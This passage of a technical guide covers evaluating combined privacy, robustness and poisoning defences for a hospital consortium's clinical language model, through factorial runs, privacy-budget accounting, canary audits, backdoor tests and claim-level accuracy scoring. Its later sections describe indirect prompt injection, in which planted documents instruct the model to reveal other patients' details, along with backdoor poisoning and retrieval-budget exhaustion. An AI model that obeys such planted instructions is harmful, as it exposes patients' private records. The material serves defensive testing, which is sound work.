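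Differential privacy alone lowers the score from 56% to 54%, and adversarial training alone lowers it to 55%. A developer who tested them separately would expect 53% from the combination, but the measured score is 49%. The interaction is therefore (49 − 54) − (55 − 56) = −4 points, an additional loss that occurs only when both methods are used together.

Three seeds are enough only if the runs are fairly consistent. If runs with identical settings have a standard deviation of s points, the interaction has a standard error of about 1.2s. With s = 1, an interaction of −4 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero and is unlikely to be chance. With s = 3, it could easily be chance. With the full set of 24 runs, the hospitals can average the interaction over the runs with and without robust aggregation, which reduces the standard error to about 0.8s. They should first check that the interaction is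 similar in both groups. If it isn't, all three protections affect one another jointly, and the average would hide this.

The choice of test questions also adds uncertainty. If each configuration is run once on 1,000 questions and gets about half of them right, independently of the others, the interaction has a standard error of about 3.2 points from this source alone. Asking every configuration the same questions reduces the error, because hard questions lower all four scores together.

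Percentage points can also be misleading for attack success rates. Suppose a backdoor works on 80% of inputs with no defence, 40% with either of two defences, and 20% with both. The formula gives (20 − 40) − (40 − 80) = +20 points, which looks like a conflict, even though each defence halves the success rate with or without the other. The hospitals should therefore compare ratios as well as differences.

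Each configuration also needs the same tuning effort, since a badly tuned baseline can make a conflict look like a benefit. For differential privacy, two kinds of run without it are useful. One keeps the large batches of private training and removes only the clipping and noise, which isolates their effect. The other uses whatever settings work best without privacy, which shows the total performance lost to the privacy guarantee.

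### When 24 runs are too many

The hospitals adjust only a million parameters, so they may be able to afford 24 runs, but a developer who trains a large model from scratch can't. Duddu and colleagues designed DEF\CON for developers in that position. They say that measuring a combination is definitive but expensive.

Of the tests that need less compute, the most useful trains four configurations: the full system, and the full system without each protection in turn. This shows how much each protection lowers accuracy in the system that doctors will use. In the invented example, removing differential privacy from the pair raises accuracy by six points, from 49% to 55%, although differential privacy alone lowers it by only two. With three protections, the test doesn't show which of the other two causes the extra loss, but it does show which protection's interactions to investigate.

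Training only the four configurations with none or exactly two of the protections on, a standard way to halve a factorial design, would not let the hospitals separate out the interactions between protections. The estimated effect of each protection would include the interaction between the other two.

The developer could also run all eight configurations on a smaller model and repeat only the surprising ones at full size. However, a small trial can understate the harm from differential privacy. With 10,000 trainable parameters instead of a million, the noise vector at the same σ is a tenth as long, while the clipped gradients can be as long as before. Interactions can also change direction with model size, as one did between the two Gemma models in *Defenses at Odds*. At a minimum, the developer should train the full-size model twice, once with the chosen combination and once with that combination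 minus the protection that looked most harmful in the trial.

### The privacy budget of the whole pipeline

The factorial test can break the privacy guarantee because half of its 24 runs train without differential privacy. If the hospitals use real notes for those runs and choose the final settings from the results, the settings depend on patients' notes in a way that no ε accounts for. The hospitals should run these comparisons on stand-in data, such as published case reports and invented notes, which uses none of the privacy budget.

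Tuning on real notes uses some of the privacy budget even if the hospitals delete every model except the best one, because the notes influence which model they keep. Adding up the ε of every run gives a valid but conservative total. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) found a substantial gap between the theoretical bound for tuning and the leakage that even strong audits could detect, and derived a tighter bound. The hospitals can use this bound where its conditions hold. The audited leakage is not a substitute for it, because an audit measures only what one particular attack achieved.

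Suppose a team tries five settings on patient notes at ε = 0.2 each, trains the final model on them at ε = 1 and uses the same notes for private retrieval at ε = 10. Simple addition gives a total ε of 12 for each note, and up to 120 for a patient with ten notes. The doctors' preference labels need a separate total because their privacy guarantee covers different people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance for anyone who has to judge such a figure. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, arrange the relevant factors in a pyramid and describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. In the 2023 draft of the guidelines, Near and Darais (2023) warn that two guarantees with the same ε aren't directly comparable if they have different values of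 δ or different units of privacy. An assessor could ask the hospitals:

- What counts as one record, and how many records can one patient have?
- What are ε and δ for everything the hospitals will release, including tuning and retrieval?
- Who sees the raw notes or updates, and what happens if one of those parties is dishonest?
- Did the hospitals write the privacy code themselves? The draft compares this to writing one's own cryptography, and recommends existing libraries.
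- Who can read the stored notes? A data breach makes the guarantee worthless, however small ε is.
- How much accuracy do patients with uncommon conditions lose?

The last question matters because small groups stand out more and may need more noise, as Gary Howarth, a co-author of the final guidelines, explains in NIST's announcement. He adds that there is no simple answer to how much usefulness to give up for privacy, and that an organisation has to decide each time it applies the method.

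### Auditing with planted records

The calculated ε assumes that the code does what the proof describes. It won't reveal that somebody saved altered copies of each note in the training folder, for example. An audit can catch such errors by planting invented records, called canaries, and checking whether membership inference detects them. By the definition of differential privacy, the attack's results put a lower limit on the true ε:

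ε ≥ ln((share of members detected − δ) / false alarm rate)

If the attack detects 5% of planted notes with 0.1% false alarms, ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. A developer who claims ε = 1 has therefore made a mistake, unless the result is a statistical accident.

An audit's result depends heavily on which records it attacks. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained 20,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the risk to each image separately. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members across the whole dataset, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

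An average over the dataset can hide a total privacy failure for one person. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived defence that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data and nothing about anybody else. If the dataset is large enough, the defence easily passes the usual test. The example is compatible with Jebreel and Sánchez's criticism that membership inference tests exaggerate the danger, because a test can overstate how many patients an attacker would identify in practice and still understate the risk to the most exposed patient.

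Nobody needs 20,000 models for a useful audit. Aerni and colleagues came close to the figure for the most exposed image with 64 models and 500 deliberately mislabelled images. Picking the 500 most exposed real images instead gave only 63%, because few images are as exposed as the worst one. The hospitals could adapt the method as follows:

1. Write 500 invented notes, each with an unusual detail that the model could know only by memorising that note.
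2. Train 64 models through the whole pipeline, including the filter and the robust rule, and put each invented note into a random half of them.
3. Attack each model with LiRA, using the other 63 for comparison.
4. Report the share of planted notes that the attack detects at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

This produces 32,000 guesses, half of them about notes the model wasn't trained on. A false alarm rate of 0.1% therefore means 16 false alarms, and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.16%. Using that higher rate to be cautious lowers the result above from ε ≥ 3.9 to ε ≥ 3.4. Guesses about the same model also aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

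The other protections affect which notes are worth planting. A poisoning filter may delete strange notes before training, in which case the audit would find no leak even if the model leaks rare genuine notes that pass the filter. The hospitals should count how many planted notes survive and rewrite those that don't. Aerni and colleagues avoided using adversarial examples as planted records because training on many of them makes the model partly robust. The model then correctly classifies even the examples left out of training, which hides the difference between included and excluded records that the attack relies on. This problem would be worse if the hospitals already use adversarial training. False doses are also a poor choice because they could teach the model errors and distort the factual accuracy results. If the unit of privacy is the patient, the hospitals should plant several notes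 for each invented patient.

The attack has to suit the defence too. HAMP, one of the five informal privacy defences that Aerni and colleagues tested, replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the same order. LiRA, which relies on those scores, detected only 2.1% of members. An attack that instead checked whether the model correctly labelled 18 slightly shifted or mirrored versions of an image detected almost three times as many. Even the choice between two versions of LiRA can change the result. In *Amulet*'s test of a deliberately overfitted model, the "offline" version was right 50.4% of the time, which is close to guessing, and the "online" version 60.7%.

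With adapted attacks and suitable planted records, the five defences leaked between two and more than 50 times as much as a standard test suggested. Their ranking also changed. A method that trains its final model only on synthetic images had looked like one of the most private, but the attack detected 72.2% of its planted records. Song and Mittal (2020) had found similar results in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*. They re-examined two defences whose designers had reported that attacks did little better than guessing, and their own attacks reached accuracies of 58.6% to 74.2%. One of the defences was no better than stopping training early.

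Song and Mittal also compute a privacy risk score for each real record, which estimates the probability that the record was in the training set. The hospitals could use such scores to find which kinds of patient are most exposed, then write planted notes that resemble those patients' notes. The hospitals should keep the scores confidential, because the scores reveal information about patients.

A good audit result can't replace a small ε. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which required an ε above 3,000. The formal guarantee was meaningless at that level, yet the most private of the five informal defences leaked ten times as much as DP-SGD, at slightly lower accuracy. DP-SGD with little noise is therefore a sensible baseline for any informal defence, but a hospital that uses it should claim only resistance to known attacks.

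### Attacks adapted to the combination

To test robustness, the hospitals should assume an attacker who knows the filter, the aggregation rule, the noise level and the retrieval software. Such an attacker would write false notes that pass the filter, choose updates that the aggregation rule accepts, and word planted documents so that they rank highly for the intended questions. Testing each defence with its own standard attack misses these tactics. In the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST (2025) recommends that people who propose a defence also try to break it, and observes that defences often look very strong until somebody tries an attack their designers hadn't foreseen. Because private training can cause gradient masking, the tests should include attacks that don't use the model's gradients.

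Poisoning tests should vary the number of planted records. The backdoor experiment in *Amulet* did this with a training set of 67,349 short texts. The table gives the share of triggered inputs for which the backdoor worked.

| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

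DP-SGD would appear to stop the attack in a test with only 67 poisoned records, but to do nothing in a test with only 3,367. The four malicious hospitals hold 20,000 notes, so the consortium has to test large numbers of poisoned records as well as small ones.

In the same experiments, a defence called ONION, which deletes words that a language model scores as unlikely in context, kept the attack's success rate between about 7% and 8% at every number of poisoned records tested. It lowered accuracy by about two points. The trigger was the meaningless string "cf", which is easy to detect, so an attack adapted to ONION would use an ordinary phrase. ONION might also delete rare drug names from clinical notes, so the hospitals would have to check its effect on factual accuracy before relying on it.

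The tests should use the same version of the model that doctors will use. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits. NIST's taxonomy cites research in which an attacker exploited this step to make a model that seemed harmless until it was compressed. It also notes that a test measures vulnerability at one moment and may underestimate the risk from attackers with more time, money or luck. The hospitals should therefore repeat the tests after each update and limit the damage a successful attack can do, for example by restricting which records the model can reach.

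### Counting true claims, false claims and refusals

Factual tests have to examine the content of answers, because perplexity can stay the same while doses become wrong. The hospitals can split each answer into claims and check them, as FactScore does, but a single percentage isn't enough. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions about doses:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
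|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 200 | 100 | 78% |
| B | 500 | 50 | 450 | 91% |

Model B looks better in the last column, but it helps with 200 fewer questions. The better choice depends on what a doctor does after a refusal. If the doctor looks the dose up in a reference, B is safer. Evaluators should also include questions that the notes and the drug reference can't answer, where declining is the right response, and score these separately.

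People need to check a sample of claims from every configuration by hand, because an automatic checker's error rate can differ between configurations. They shouldn't know which model wrote each claim. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If it accepts 62% of a model's claims, the share that are true is (62 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 60%. If another configuration's errors are more plausible and the checker accepts 30% of them, the same 62% acceptance rate means that only (62 − 30)/(90 − 30), or about 53%, of the claims are true.

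Two further breakdowns would help the hospitals find the cause of an error. The first groups questions by how many patients' notes state the fact, because private training tends to lose rare facts first. If accuracy falls only for facts from fewer than ten patients, a different aggregation rule probably won't restore them, but a public document might. The second compares answers with and without retrieved documents. A model that has lost a dose can still answer correctly from a good document, so the loss may go unnoticed until retrieval fails.

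### Attacks from one objective to another

An attack on one objective can also harm another. Poisoning can increase leakage, as it did in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*. To test for this, the hospitals can train the audit models twice, with the same invented notes in the same places, and add an attacker's records the second time. If the audit's attack detects 0.2% of the invented notes in the clean models and 6% in the poisoned ones, poisoning caused the difference.

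With a defence called SELENA, one record can still expose another. SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate, for each record, only the models that didn't train on it. Its designers proved that this reveals nothing about a record to an attacker who queries the model only on that record, but the proof doesn't cover the effect of similar records. Aerni and colleagues detected 13.8% of mislabelled images when each was the only one of its kind. They detected 52.7% when a near-copy of each was also in the training data half of the time, and almost all when the near-copy was always there. Somebody who already knew the contents of a patient's note could therefore plant a near-copy to find out whether the original was in the training data, although Aerni and colleagues didn't present their result as a poisoning attack.

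Differential privacy with a small ε prevents records planted by an attacker from making notes much easier to detect. If poisoning has this effect on a model with a stated ε of 1, the hospitals should look for an error in the code or a filter that compares notes with each other.

The document store allows a more direct attack. A planted document can contain false facts, but it can also contain instructions that the model may follow. NIST's taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection and describes attacks in which such instructions made a model send a user's uploaded data to an address the attacker controlled. The hospitals can test for this by planting a harmless document with an instruction to add another patient's details to the answer, then checking whether any appear. A poisoning test that checks only for wrong doses would record this attack as unsuccessful even if it revealed every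 retrieved note.

Attackers can also exploit the protections themselves. If each document has a limited privacy budget for retrieval, an attacker with access to the system can ask questions about one drug until every note about it has used up its budget. Doctors who then ask about that drug get answers without supporting documents. No private information leaks and nobody plants a false record, so neither a privacy test nor a poisoning test would reveal the problem. To find it, the hospitals have to measure factual accuracy before and after a burst of questions. They may also need to limit how many questions each user can ask.

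Altered inputs can cause false statements as well as wrong labels. The hospitals should ask each factual question again with the alterations listed in their specification, and score the claims in the new answers for accuracy. Measuring how similar the new answer is to the old one isn't enough, because a single changed digit can make a dose dangerous.

### What Amulet automates

*Amulet* provides ready-made code for many of these tests. It covers eight risks: adversarial examples, poisoning, model theft, membership inference, guessing a person's hidden attributes, reconstructing training data, inferring overall properties of the training data, and discrimination between groups. For most risks, it includes at least one attack, one defence and a set of metrics. These share the same interface, so a developer can apply a defence against one risk and then measure its effect on another. Its developers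 added language models without changing any existing attack or defence.

In its experiments, the results varied greatly with the data and settings. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on an attacker's ability to guess people's race or sex. It often made a stolen copy of a model agree more closely with the original, but on harder datasets the original had become less accurate, so the copy reproduced its mistakes too. Removing outliers hardly affected model theft but reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, removing 10% of the training images lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 75.4%.

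The hospitals would still have to write much of the evaluation themselves. *Amulet* can't yet combine several defences that act during training, such as DP-SGD and adversarial training, so it can't run the eight configurations. It also has no measure of factual accuracy. It would be most useful for running the standard attacks. The hospitals could compare the results with published figures before adapting the attacks to their own system.

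### Reporting a frontier

The hospitals will end up with several candidate systems, none of which is best at everything. NIST's taxonomy states that there is usually no mathematically best trade-off, and recommends comparing systems on a Pareto plot, which has one axis for each property. A system is on the frontier if no other system is better on one property without being worse on another. Here are four invented candidates:

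| System | ε for each patient | Backdoor success with 500 planted notes | Correct doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3% | 88% |
| B | 3 | 6% | 94% |
| C | 3 | 15% | 92% |
| D | 8 | 12% | 97% |

The hospitals can reject C, because B has the same ε and is better on both other measures. A, B and D are all on the frontier. Any of them could have the highest total score, depending on the weights, and a high score for doses could hide weak privacy. Setting a required level for each measure avoids this. If the hospitals decide in advance that ε must be at most 4, backdoor success at most 10% and correct doses at least 90%, only B qualifies. If they set the levels after seeing the table, they could justify whichever system they already preferred.

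Confidence intervals show whether a system meets a minimum. If B's 94% comes from 500 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 92% to 96%, so B passes. If it comes from 100 questions, the interval runs from about 88% to 97%, and the hospitals need more questions to tell whether B passes. Rare but serious errors require even more questions. If 300 test questions produce no tenfold overdose, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which questions were chosen, so the hospitals should also report how much the results vary between seeds.

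The highest score among many candidates tends to overstate that system's performance. If eight systems are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will exceed the true value by 1.4 points on average. The hospitals should therefore keep a set of questions that nobody uses until they have chosen a system, and publish that system's score on the set.

Comparisons with other groups' published results need more caution. According to NIST's taxonomy, papers on attacks and defences routinely use different assumptions and methods, so their figures often aren't comparable. If a new defence does better on one property and worse on another, whether it is an improvement depends on which property matters more. The hospitals can decide that for their own patients if they have measured both properties on the same system.

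### Failures and the tests that reveal them

| Failure | How it shows | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Two protections interfere with each other | The combination loses more accuracy than the separate losses add up to | Training with each protection on and off |
| The stated ε leaves out tuning or retrieval | The figure covers only the final training run | Recalculating the budget for the whole pipeline |
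| The privacy code contains an error | An attack detects more planted notes than ε allows | An audit with planted notes and LiRA |
| A few patients are highly exposed | Attack success is low on average but high for unusual notes | Membership inference on planted notes that resemble the most exposed ones |
| The filter removes the planted notes | The audit finds no leak at all | Counting the planted notes that reach training |
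| The model only seems robust | Gradient attacks fail, but examples from another model succeed | Transferred attacks and attacks that use only the answers |
| Protection against backdoors runs out | Attack success jumps as the attacker plants more notes | Varying the number of poisoned notes |
| Poisoning increases leakage | The attack detects more of the same planted notes after poisoning | Paired audits with and without poisoned notes |
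| A planted document exposes private ones | Answers contain another patient's details | Harmless documents with hidden instructions |
| An attacker uses up the retrieval budget | Answers about one drug get worse after many questions | Factual tests before and after a burst of questions |
| The text is fluent but false | Perplexity stays steady while the share of true claims falls | Scoring claims, with a sample checked by hand |
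| Refusals make the model look accurate | The share of right answers rises while their number falls | Counting right, wrong and declined answers separately |
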